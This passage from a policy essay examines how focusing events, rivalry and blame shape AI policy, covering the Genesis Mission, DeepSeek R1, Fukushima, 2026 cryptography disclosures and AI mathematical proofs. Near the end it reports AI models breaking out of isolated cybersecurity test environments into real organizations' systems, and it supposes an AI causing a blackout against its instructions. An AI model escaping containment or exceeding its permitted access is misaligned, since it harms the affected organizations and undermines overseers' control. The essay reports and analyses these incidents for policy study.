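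The AlphaGo matches would not count as a focusing event under Birkland's definition, because DeepMind arranged them in advance and nobody was hurt. They mattered mainly because China's leaders could read the results as evidence that foreign companies were ahead.

Fear of China soon influenced US policy too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions in 2019 when he asked technology companies to work with the military. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the Pentagon, used the same argument to push for larger budgets. The Defense Department's request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Unlike Szilard and Bush, the companies stood to profit from the threat they described.

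### The Genesis Mission

Trump signed the order that launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025. The order calls the programme "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". CAFE, a legal commentary site, quotes this line with disapproval.

The order directs the Energy Department to connect its laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in a single research platform. It gives the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to show the platform working on one of them. The Spectator Australia (2025) also describes a commitment by government departments to secure enough energy and computing power.

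The order could not provide money itself, because only Congress can appropriate it. It uses the phrase "subject to available appropriations" six times, according to an opinion piece in the South China Morning Post. Congress had set aside $150 million for related work in July 2025, and the Energy Department announced about $320 million in AI research awards that December. Those awards equal about 0.1% of private investment in American AI that year. The Manhattan Project, by comparison, cost $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money.

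Ownership differs as well. The *South China Morning Post* piece points out that the wartime government took the land, hired the scientists and controlled the patents, while the Genesis order has the energy secretary seek access to companies' proprietary data and write rules on who will own the results. It likens Washington to a customer waiting in line. The piece slightly overstates the contrast, since Bush's office also relied on universities and companies. Still, the government was the only possible buyer of an atomic bomb in 1942, while AI companies have hundreds of millions of other customers.

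No single event seems to have triggered the order. The release of DeepSeek's model in January 2025 is the best candidate, because the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" a month later. But the order came ten months after the release, and much of its content is older than the model. The Energy Department had proposed a similar programme for AI in science under President Biden in 2024, and a commission advising Congress had called for an AGI Manhattan Project that November. The department also called on social media for a "new Manhattan Project", which Common Dreams' *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* attacked as a step towards an arms race.

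Another explanation, in The Spectator Australia, is that the White House timed the announcement to reassure people who feared that AI was mostly hype, at a time when technology share prices were unstable. That may explain why the announcement came that week, but the programme itself looks more like the product of what Howlett called a discretionary window, in which a politician chooses to raise an issue. Officials had a proposal, a department with suitable laboratories and a president willing to sign. This was enough for an executive order, but so far spending has been closer to that of an ordinary research programme than a crash programme.

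### Objections to the nuclear analogy

Calling Genesis a Manhattan Project helps give AI the policy image of a weapon that one side will get first. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. She accepts one similarity, that in both cases a single person holds an alarming amount of power. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can release a model that may eventually affect millions of people.

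However, AI and nuclear weapons cause harm in different ways. A nuclear weapon does its damage when a government uses it, while an AI model may do most of its damage after its release, when members of the public use it for cyberattacks or to help make biological weapons. Unlike nuclear weapons, AI models are released to the public and improved every few months. Rules modeled on those for nuclear weapons, which mainly govern a few states, would miss much of what can go wrong with a product that anyone can use. Gibbons wants the government to have more time to deal with these threats, which a race to build AI first would not provide.

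In Caixin's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* ("No, the AI race is not today's Manhattan Project", 2026), the economic historian Adam Tooze argues that the White House compares AI to the Manhattan Project to create urgency and drama while also comforting people. The comparison suggests that the government is in charge of a dangerous technology, as it was at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb. Tooze thinks this sanitizes the present danger, because AI came from private companies and from the commercial logic of search engines and advertising.

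China-US Focus also objects on practical grounds that concentrating resources on one breakthrough suited the 1940s but not AI. This is less convincing for the largest AI models, whose training does depend on concentrated money and chips. It fits Genesis better, because a platform for many kinds of science has no single moment of success comparable to the first atomic test.

Tooze's point applies most directly to mobilization without a public shock. In 1941 the physicists needed the government because nobody else would pay for a uranium factory. AI companies already have their own facilities, so officials who want to act quietly depend on what the companies choose to tell them.

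### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

In 2026 American AI companies told officials, months before the public heard, about a danger to cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers, messages and passwords private. Anthropic had already done the same with Claude Mythos.

The first findings were public. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use, but later findings did, and the companies kept those private.

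*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The talks, which began in the summer, were with the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and protects the government's own, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models. The administration then asked the companies to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it.

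*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report in Geo News based on two anonymous sources, reports that Anthropic had held back such research since October and that Google had nearly stopped its own in November. The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and give the agency a first look at important findings. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

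The government went public on 2 December, when the NSA and two other agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA separately told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes coordinated statements from the companies and the government on 5 December as an attempt to calm people after a week of mixed messages.

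In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the two companies confirmed that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, had restricted access to the findings, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not mention a pause, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They also promised to move their own systems to the new cryptography in the first half of 2027, years ahead of plan.

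Whether the NSA asked for a pause remains in dispute. Several news organizations reported that it had, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies conduct such work. But Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported on 8 December that the agency was pushing back on those accounts. If companies felt unable to refuse a request, the agency that made it could still see their compliance as voluntary.

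If the reports are right, public alarm cannot have caused the pause, because the companies stopped work up to two months before the public knew of any weakness. The announcement of 2 December resulted from the private talks. The scale was small compared with the Manhattan Project. Officials restrained one line of research at a few companies and were speeding up the replacement of old encryption, a policy that Trump had already ordered in June and that the private findings made urgent.

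Secrecy caused problems here too. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the government did not name the affected algorithms and that the experts who knew them had promised to keep quiet. Outsiders had to infer the danger from hints, and Soghoian, a cybersecurity specialist, fears that panic will lead to rushed upgrades that break important systems. He also told Reuters that the restrictions would fail because foreign companies could do the same mathematics. One of Reuters's sources said Anthropic lost nearly two months, at a time when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. Those estimates compare AI models in general, so China could be more or less than 90 days from the same discoveries.

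### When officials can mobilize quietly

Executive authority matters most in all these cases. Roosevelt, China's State Council and Trump could each start a programme without a new law, and the NSA apparently needed only to ask. In the United States, money limits this authority. Roosevelt avoided that limit because Congress was funding a world war, but Genesis has not. Slowing a few companies costs much less than a crash programme, so a president can get further without Congress by slowing them than by trying to outspend them, at least while the companies cooperate.

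Each case involved a feared rival, whether Germany, Google or China. The fear made officials willing to act on possible harm, and it did not have to be accurate to do so. It usually pushed them to go faster, but the cryptography episode shows that it can also give them a reason to stop if they think a rival might steal the results.

Officials also needed experts they trusted, because no disaster had shown them the problem. Vannevar Bush could vouch for the physicists, and Chinese leaders could turn to the Academy of Engineering. As of 2026, the AI experts work for the companies whose research is in question. They see new abilities first, which makes an early warning more likely, but the government has to rely on them to be candid. The NSA can check claims about cryptography because it employs many mathematicians. Few agencies could do the same for claims about AI that designs pathogens or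 improves itself.

Secrecy is the least essential of the four, since China's plan and Genesis were both announced publicly. It helps most when publicity would alert a rival or give opponents a chance to organize, and it becomes harder to maintain as a programme grows. The cryptography talks stayed private for several months while they involved a few companies and agencies. But replacing the encryption required the cooperation of banks, software makers and thousands of network operators, so the government had to share some information with them.

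## How blame decides the direction of the response

The officials behind the Manhattan Project largely agreed on what they feared, but after a public disaster people usually argue over who caused the harm. The answer that prevails affects whether the government builds more of a technology, restricts it or leaves it alone.

### Causal stories and their remedies

In a 1989 article, reprinted as *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (2022), the political scientist Deborah Stone argued that a bad condition becomes a political problem only when people stop attributing it to fate and instead attribute it to human beings who could have acted differently.

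An accident, such as a flood, is a harm that nobody caused on purpose. It calls for relief and rebuilding, since there is nobody to punish. An intentional harm is one that somebody caused knowingly, and the usual remedies are punishment and prohibition. *Developing Causal Stories*, part of a public administration textbook, gives the example of cigarette manufacturers that kept selling tobacco after they had evidence of its dangers.

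Stone called harms "inadvertent" when they result from deliberate acts but nobody intended them. These include negligence and unforeseen side effects, which call for different remedies. If a company was careless, the government can set safety standards, send inspectors or let victims sue. If a well-meant policy had a bad side effect, the obvious remedy is to amend it. The textbook's example is the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, which aimed to close gaps in school achievement but also encouraged schools to teach to the test and neglect art and history.

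Stone's remaining type is the mechanical cause, which covers things that "have no will of their own but are designed, programmed, or trained" to produce certain results. Responsibility passes to whoever designed or directed them. AI is hard to place in this scheme because developers train a model, but it may do things they never wanted, and Stone listed "machines that run amok" alongside earthquakes as accidents. The same failure could therefore be attributed to the developer's design or carelessness, or to bad luck. Victims will usually blame carelessness, while developers will usually call the failure bad luck.

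A new causal story can change policy even when the harm stays the same. For decades Americans mostly blamed road deaths on bad drivers, so the problem fell to the police and driving schools. In his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader blamed the design of the cars. Congress authorized federal safety standards for vehicles the following year, which put engineers and regulators in charge of much of the problem.

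### How governments and critics frame a crisis

*Crisis exploitation*, by Boin, 't Hart and McConnell, draws on 15 cases to explain how governments and their critics compete to interpret a crisis. Some people call the event an unfortunate incident with no wider meaning. Others see a grave threat to arrangements that were working and ask the country to rally behind them. Critics of the government treat the crisis as proof that those arrangements were faulty.

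Officeholders generally do better when people blame a crisis on causes abroad or beyond anyone's control, while their critics do better when people blame government policy. According to *Framing the global economic downturn*, the opening for radical reform is widest when people think the crisis is severe and blame it on foreseeable, avoidable faults in existing policy.

The Madrid train bombings show how much can depend on who carried out an attack. The bombs killed more than 190 people on 11 March 2004, three days before a general election. The Spanish government blamed ETA, a Basque separatist group it had long taken a hard line against. Evidence soon pointed to Islamists instead, which drew attention to the government's unpopular support for the Iraq war. The government lost the election, and its successor withdrew Spanish troops from Iraq within weeks of taking office. The economist José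 Montalvo later compared residents' votes with votes Spaniards abroad had cast before the attack, and concluded that the bombing changed the result. His comparison can't separate anger about the war from anger at the government for blaming the wrong group.

Governments can also respond too strongly. In *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment*, the political scientist Moshe Maor defines overreaction as a policy that imposes social costs without offsetting benefits. His earlier article *Policy overreaction* (2012) starts from people's tendency to trust their intuitions too much, and allows for overreaction to good news as well as bad. A crash programme after a scientific triumph could therefore be an overreaction, just as a ban after an accident could. *Deliberate disproportionate policy response* (Maor 2021) adds that leaders sometimes overreact on purpose, mostly when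 they are vulnerable to voters. Such leaders have good reason to act against whomever voters already blame.

Maor judges overreaction by perceived as well as objective costs and benefits, so people who disagree about the cause of a crisis will often disagree about whether the government overreacted. A ban on a class of AI models would look excessive to someone who blamed a blackout on foreign hackers, and overdue to someone who blamed the models.

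### Mass shootings and state gun laws

The best statistical evidence that one kind of event can push policy in opposite directions comes from American gun laws. *The impact of mass shootings on gun policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020) covers more than 20,000 firearm bills from all 50 states over about 25 years. It compares the number of bills in a state after a mass shooting with that state's usual number, and with the number in states that had no shooting that year. Nobody can predict which state will have a mass shooting in a given year, so the comparison works somewhat like an experiment.

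A mass shooting increased the number of firearm bills introduced in that state over the following year by about 15%. The effect was larger when the shooting received more news coverage. Mass shootings account for a tiny share of gun deaths, but each mass shooting death had about 66 times as much effect on the number of bills as an ordinary gun homicide.

The laws that passed depended on who controlled the legislature. In Republican-controlled legislatures, the number of laws loosening gun restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a mass shooting. The researchers found no significant change in the laws enacted where Democrats were in control, though they could have missed a modest effect. The data end in 2014, before gun-control groups had built much of their present organization. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that he expected better-informed campaigners to be ready with specific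 policies each time the issue made news.

Each response rests on a different explanation of mass shootings. If easy access to guns causes them, legislators should restrict guns. If the cause is a murderer who finds unarmed victims, letting more law-abiding people carry guns looks like protection. Harm done with a technology can therefore lead a government to spread that technology further.

The researchers measured party control, not whom legislators blamed. Legislators may have wanted looser gun laws all along and chosen a causal story to fit. In that case, blame helps them justify the direction of policy more than it determines it. These two roles of blame are very hard to separate on an issue as old as gun control.

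### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Every government with nuclear power saw the same accident.

Months before the Fukushima accident, Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of Germany's reactors by an average of 12 years. Within days of the accident it ordered the oldest ones to shut down, and that summer parliament voted to close all of them by the end of 2022. Merkel argued that if a country as technically advanced as Japan could not control the risk, Germany should not take it either. A German safety review that May had found the country's plants better protected against floods and power failures than Fukushima was, but it had little effect because the decision rested on distrust of the technology as a whole.

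Britain's chief nuclear inspector concluded that the accident gave no reason to curtail the country's nuclear plants, because Britain did not face earthquakes and tsunamis on that scale. The government went ahead with plans for new reactors. China stopped approving new plants while it reviewed their safety, then resumed in October 2012 and built more reactors than any other country over the following decade.

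The dispute over the cause was sharpest in Japan. The plant's owner, Tepco, argued that nobody could have expected such a large tsunami. A commission appointed by parliament rejected this in 2012, calling the accident "profoundly manmade" and blaming Tepco, the regulators and the close relations between them. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator, which had belonged to a ministry that promoted nuclear power, with an independent one. The commission's account supported stricter supervision without requiring Japan to give up nuclear power. The country restarted its first reactors under the new rules in 2015.

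Politics from before the accident explain part of the difference between countries. Germany had a strong anti-nuclear movement and had already legislated a phase-out in 2002, while Britain's main parties mostly supported new plants. But those politics alone don't easily explain Merkel's reversal, because she had chosen the opposite policy the previous autumn. An important state election two weeks after the accident gave her another reason to move quickly, which fits Maor's account of vulnerable leaders.

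### One blackout, four culprits

Suppose tens of millions of Americans lose power for three days. Investigators find that an AI system sent the commands that shut down grid equipment, but they don't yet know why.

If officials conclude that a foreign state directed the system, they will probably treat the blackout as an attack. After Russian hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, the United States eventually charged several Russian military intelligence officers. An attack in the United States would bring calls for sanctions, retaliation and tighter limits on chip exports. It would also strengthen the case for spending more on AI to defend the American grid and to threaten the attacker's grid.

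If a criminal gang were blamed, the police would handle the matter at first. Officials might require AI companies to check their customers' identities and to keep the models best at hacking away from the public. These rules would narrow access to AI but do little to slow its development. The response might extend beyond the criminals, though. After a gang's ransomware led Colonial Pipeline to shut a major American fuel pipeline in 2021, the government pursued the gang and recovered part of the ransom, but it also imposed cybersecurity rules on pipeline operators.

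The blackout of August 2003 is a close precedent for a disaster blamed on a company's negligence. It hit about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and officials in each country at first blamed the other. Investigators traced it to an Ohio utility that had let trees grow into its power lines and had not noticed that its alarm software had failed. Congress responded in 2005 by making the industry's voluntary reliability standards mandatory. The equivalent for AI would be compulsory testing, inspections and liability, which would delay the use of AI in power stations and hospitals more than the training of new models.

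No blackout has been blamed on an AI system that acted against its instructions. If one were, officials could not solve the problem by arresting an attacker or fining a careless operator, because other copies of the model might behave the same way. Blaming the AI system itself would therefore create the strongest case for drastic restraint, such as withdrawing the model, limiting what AI systems may do without supervision or pausing the training of more capable ones. Some officials would instead favour a faster programme of safety research, which could require more powerful models to study.

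People may be reluctant to accept this last explanation. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found that participants assigned more causality and blame to a human than to an AI that had performed the same action. In one comparison, however, they rated the AI higher than the human for causality, blame and foreseeability. When the researchers described the AI as a language model plus an agentic tool that acted on the world, participants saw the tool as the greater cause. If voters reason the same way, they could blame the company that deployed an AI agent rather than the laboratory that trained the model inside it.

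Early evidence after a blackout would be ambiguous, and several influential people would prefer a foreign culprit, because regulators would then not have to explain what they had missed and the AI company could present itself as a victim. The company would weaken that account if it disclosed misconduct by its own system, as several companies did in 2026 after their AI agents broke into outside computers. The causes could also overlap if a foreign state used an American model that its developer had failed to secure. That would strengthen the case for an AI race and the case for regulation equally.

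### DeepSeek R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek provided a real test case of a rival's success when it released R1 on 20 January 2025. The model, which worked through problems step by step, roughly matched OpenAI's best publicly available reasoning model at the time, and anyone could download it. DeepSeek had put the cost of the final training run for R1's underlying model at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and the purchase of chips.

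On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, a loss of almost $600 billion and the largest one-day loss for any company in American stock market history. The day before, the investor Marc Andreessen had called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry. The Sputnik comparison was still in use in July 2026, when *China's Sputnik moment* (Siskind, 2026) compared Sputnik to an AI model trained in China.

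Americans agreed that DeepSeek had done well but disagreed about why. Supporters of limits on chip exports argued that the company had relied on chips it obtained before the rules were tightened, so Washington should close the remaining gaps. Opponents replied that the limits had backfired because scarcity forced DeepSeek's engineers to become more efficient. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, and treated the problem as theft. Advocates of open models credited DeepSeek's openness and wanted American companies to copy it. These explanations supported different policies, but none was a reason for the United States to slow its own AI development.

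Several of the measures that people associate with R1 had other origins.

| Measure | Date | Connection to R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate, a private plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, announced at the White House | 21 January 2025 | None; the companies had planned it beforehand |
| Trump's order to remove barriers to American AI leadership | 23 January 2025 | None apparent; he had promised during the campaign to undo Biden's AI policy |
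| Senator Josh Hawley's bill to cut AI ties with China | 29 January 2025 | Strong, but it did not become law |
| Bans on DeepSeek on government devices in Texas, New York, Australia and elsewhere | From late January 2025 | Direct; the bans named DeepSeek |
| Licence requirement for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China | April 2025 | Partial; officials had discussed limits before R1, and Trump allowed sales again that summer |
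| The White House's AI Action Plan | July 2025 | Weak; the order of 23 January had already called for a plan |

The bans on government devices are the clearest result, and they cost almost nothing. R1 may have made officials more determined to accelerate American AI, but they had chosen that course before the market fell. Congress did not create an agency or fund a crash programme, as it had within a year of Sputnik. The rule about rivals correctly predicts the direction of the policy here, but the event explains little of it.

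### Why rivals encourage a race and accidents encourage restraint

Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group's commentary, describes two narratives behind American AI policy. In one, AI might escape human control, so governments should work together to slow it down. In the other, the United States is racing China, so it should develop AI faster on its own and avoid rules that get in the way. The commentary points out that the two narratives are incompatible, but that many companies and officials want to believe both.

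Much of the difference comes from what a government can do about each danger. Washington can order an American company to withdraw a dangerous model, but it can't order a laboratory in China to do so. It can try to counter a foreign rival by building better systems, blocking the rival's access to chips or negotiating, which is usually the slowest option. Officials may also think that holding back American companies would achieve little if China built the same system a few months later. A race also has well-funded advocates, because it brings contracts to AI companies and larger budgets to defence agencies, while restraint imposes costs on both.

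Rival states have sometimes responded to a crisis with restraint. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Within a year they had set up a direct line between their leaders and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Each had come to see nuclear war itself as a danger, as well as the other country.

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace AI development. The United States could seek China's cooperation on this while denying it advanced chips, though doing both would be difficult. It negotiated arms limits with the Soviet Union while restricting Soviet access to Western technology. This precedent weakens one of the Internet Governance Project's criticisms of the letter, that the combination is incoherent.

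Competition with a rival can also lead a government to restrict its own companies. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, until the government lifted the order on 30 June. The following month, as Chinese open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) gained ground, there was talk in Washington of banning them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter opposing a ban, and more than 100 companies signed it.

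Domestic harm does not always lead to restraint. In January 1967 a fire during a launch pad test killed three Apollo astronauts. NASA redesigned the spacecraft and still landed people on the Moon in 1969, because the United States still wanted to beat the Soviet Union. Officials who fear attacks that use AI to find software flaws may likewise want defenders to get better AI sooner, much as Republican legislators respond to shootings by making it easier to carry a gun.

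### Party politics and AI

The two American parties settled long ago whom to blame for gun violence, but their positions on AI have been less predictable. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) draws on a survey of state legislators from late 2021 and early 2022 and on case studies of debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. It reports broad support in both parties, even for regulation. Only 129 of the 7,355 legislators contacted took part in the survey, although they resembled legislators as a whole fairly well. The case studies covered only laws that passed, which probably made cooperation between the parties look more common than it was.

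The researchers identify four things that can turn a new issue into a partisan one: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part, and which existing policy area the issue becomes attached to. Skilled advocates place a proposal in whichever policy area offers the least resistance, a tactic called "subsystem shopping". An AI bill may attract little partisan conflict as disaster planning, for example, but a great deal as criminal justice. After the imagined blackout, the parties could cooperate if an energy committee treated the failure as a reliability problem, but they might divide if it became an argument about the size of government.

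Jacobson and colleagues think opportunities for cooperation have narrowed since 2022, as lobbying became more organized and legislators moved from studying AI to proposing stricter rules. But the parties have not fully split over AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules, and by mid-2026 the Trump administration was divided over how much to control new models.

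Public opinion may not decide the direction of the response either. Schiff's *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), a study of social media, found that Congress followed the public only on AI's economic effects. Its Twitter messages date from before ChatGPT, and Twitter users are not typical voters. But if the pattern still holds, an AI failure that people describe as a threat to their jobs or savings would influence Congress more than one they describe as unethical.

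## Which AI developments fit the profile

People argue over blame only after an event has drawn attention, and AI developments differ widely in how likely they are to draw it. The table shows how six AI developments from 2022 to 2026 fare against seven tests. The first five are Birkland's conditions for a potential focusing event, and the last two, vividness and a clear cause, are often added to them.

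The entries are judgements, and those on harm are the easiest to dispute, because the definition requires only that people can reasonably describe an event as harmful.

| Development | Sudden | Rare | Harmful | Concentrated | Known to all at once | Vivid | Clear cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Yes: its popularity surprised legislators | Yes: no chatbot had spread so fast | Partly: people feared many different harms | No: users were everywhere | Yes: anyone could try it | Yes: people saw it for themselves | Partly: one company, but no single harm |
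| AI proofs, autumn 2026 | Yes: old problems fell within weeks | Partly: several came close together | No: there were no victims | No: nobody was hurt anywhere | Yes: the companies published them | No: few people can follow a proof | Yes: AI models found the arguments |
| Break-ins during tests, 2026 | Yes: outsiders had no warning | At first: other companies then reported more | Yes: limited damage, with worse possible | Partly: a few organizations, mostly unnamed | Nearly: EU officials heard shortly before | No: there was little to see | Partly: companies admitted them, but explanations differed |
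| PHP flaws, October 2026 | Yes: word leaked early | Partly: few flaws affect so many sites | Possibly: no reports of mass attacks | No: most websites use PHP | Nearly: the leak was public | Somewhat: famous sites limited access | No: AI found flaws that people had made |
| Job losses and electricity bills | No: the figures move month by month | No: layoffs and price rises are routine | Yes: people lose income | Partly: young workers, areas near data centres | No: the evidence builds up gradually | Sometimes: through individual stories | No: AI is one cause among several |
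| Claude Mythos, 2026 | Partly: Anthropic chose the date | Yes: companies seldom withhold a finished model | Possibly: attackers could use its skills | Partly: operators of vulnerable software | No: officials heard first | No: there was no visible damage | Yes: one named model |

None of the six passes every test. The break-ins come closest to Birkland's five conditions, although ChatGPT was far better known.

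### ChatGPT and the laws of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024) that the popularity of such systems surprised EU legislators. The launch itself would not count as a focusing event under Birkland's definition, because OpenAI planned it. But the company did not control how quickly people adopted the chatbot, which is what surprised officials.

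A great deal of policy activity followed. According to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), in 2023 the EU made progress on its AI Act, Britain published a white paper and hosted an international safety summit, and China put an AI law on its legislative agenda. The United States passed no comprehensive law, but individual states addressed particular uses, such as AI in policing and deepfakes in political advertising. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* counts one state AI law in 2016, 49 in 2023 and 131 in 2024. *2025 State of State AI Policy*, which counts differently, reports 99 laws in 2024 and 144 in 2025.

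Some of this would have happened anyway. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, with rules that depended on what people used a system for, which left a gap for general-purpose models. Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act* says that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, and others pointed out the gap in August 2021, and that ChatGPT made it "politically impossible to ignore". The article comes from the institute, which has an interest in having been right early, but it fits Kingdon's view that events work best when they confirm an existing worry. The EU also had a bill in progress, so legislators could add rules for these models without starting again.

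Legislators could add those rules without thinking about AI differently. CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study of parliamentary documents from 2020 to 2024 by Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer, which found that the Parliament's narratives, including its confidence that coordinated regulation could govern AI, hardly changed after ChatGPT. In Britain, the image of AI changed more than the law did. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) finds that the government changed its approach in response to a perceived threat to humanity. The immediate results were the summit and a state institute for testing models.

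The missing condition was concentrated harm, and its absence probably mattered. After an oil spill, legislators know roughly what they are trying to prevent. ChatGPT had no victims to compensate and no failure to investigate, so governments mostly continued with what they were already working on. People outside government also had more room to define the problem. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) studied opinion articles in leading Swedish newspapers and found, in what they call preliminary results, that academics were steering the debate while politicians stayed relatively quiet.

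*Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2025) calls ChatGPT's launch a focusing event in Kingdon's looser sense, and argues that it helped concentrate power in the largest technology companies. AI companies could present ChatGPT as a success and themselves as the experts on it, whereas an oil company had good reason to avoid talking about its spill. The release of DeepSeek R1 also had no victims, but Americans could at least agree that it showed a rival catching up.

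### The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026

In November 2026 AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. VP ≠ VNP means that no efficient sequence of additions and multiplications can compute a formula called the permanent for large tables of numbers. It is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science, and had been open since the late 1970s.

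On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. According to the mathematics blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* (2026), an internal model found the argument and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

These results were sudden, and nobody doubted who had produced them, but they do not meet the harm criterion because a solved problem has no victims. People who cannot follow a proof also have to rely on experts to explain why it matters. The proofs are better suited to changing the minds of people who already follow AI. For example, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that progress in mathematics was a major reason to expect AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple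 of years.

In the cryptography talks of the same year, officials could see who might be harmed, and they reportedly asked for a pause. The proofs appear to have drawn no comparable official response, which suggests how much the lack of a visible harm mattered. The comparison is imperfect because the talks began in the summer, before the best-known proofs, and involved an agency whose job is codes. Still, it suggests that a scientific result prompts officials to act when someone they trust can connect it to a specific danger, as physicists did with uranium in 1939.

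### Break-ins during safety tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment during a cybersecurity test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour on 23 July. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organizations, and it disclosed them on 30 July. The test instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the Claude models connected.

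The earliest of these three incidents dated from April. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic later described a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It identified this incident in August and disclosed it in September, more than seven months after it happened. Meta and Google each reported an incident as well, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

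Members of Congress reacted to OpenAI's disclosure within two days. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes two bipartisan bills. One would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down models that endanger lives or the economy, and the other would require independent security audits of the most powerful models. Both ideas predated the disclosure. California's legislature had passed a bill with a "kill switch" requirement in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Senator Mark Warner had already proposed mandatory testing by the National Security Agency, and after the disclosure he said the incident was "precisely why" the country needed it.

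Attention continued into the autumn, but the break-ins were no longer the only reason. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI through a subcommittee that oversees disaster management. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that his letter called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and cited three Anthropic researchers who had just put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes a safety bill that senators from both parties were negotiating. Unnamed sources said the senators were mainly responding to the resignation of another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, who had warned that the race to build self-improving AI could cause human extinction.

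A resignation meets almost none of Birkland's conditions. Its apparent influence suggests that the break-ins and the warnings reinforced each other. The break-ins did modest damage, and it took people with inside knowledge to persuade senators that this was a sign of something much worse. LaCasse still thought Congress was unlikely to pass a safety law before the November elections.

The European Commission could act under an existing law, the AI Act. Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, reported on 31 July that both companies had briefed the Commission about the break-ins before going public. Two days later the Commission gained the power to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models. By late August it had sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests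 from EU on safety, transparency measures*, described this as its first regulatory step under the act. The requests were broader than an inquiry into the break-ins, and a Commission spokesman quoted in AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) said they dealt mostly with safety and copyright.

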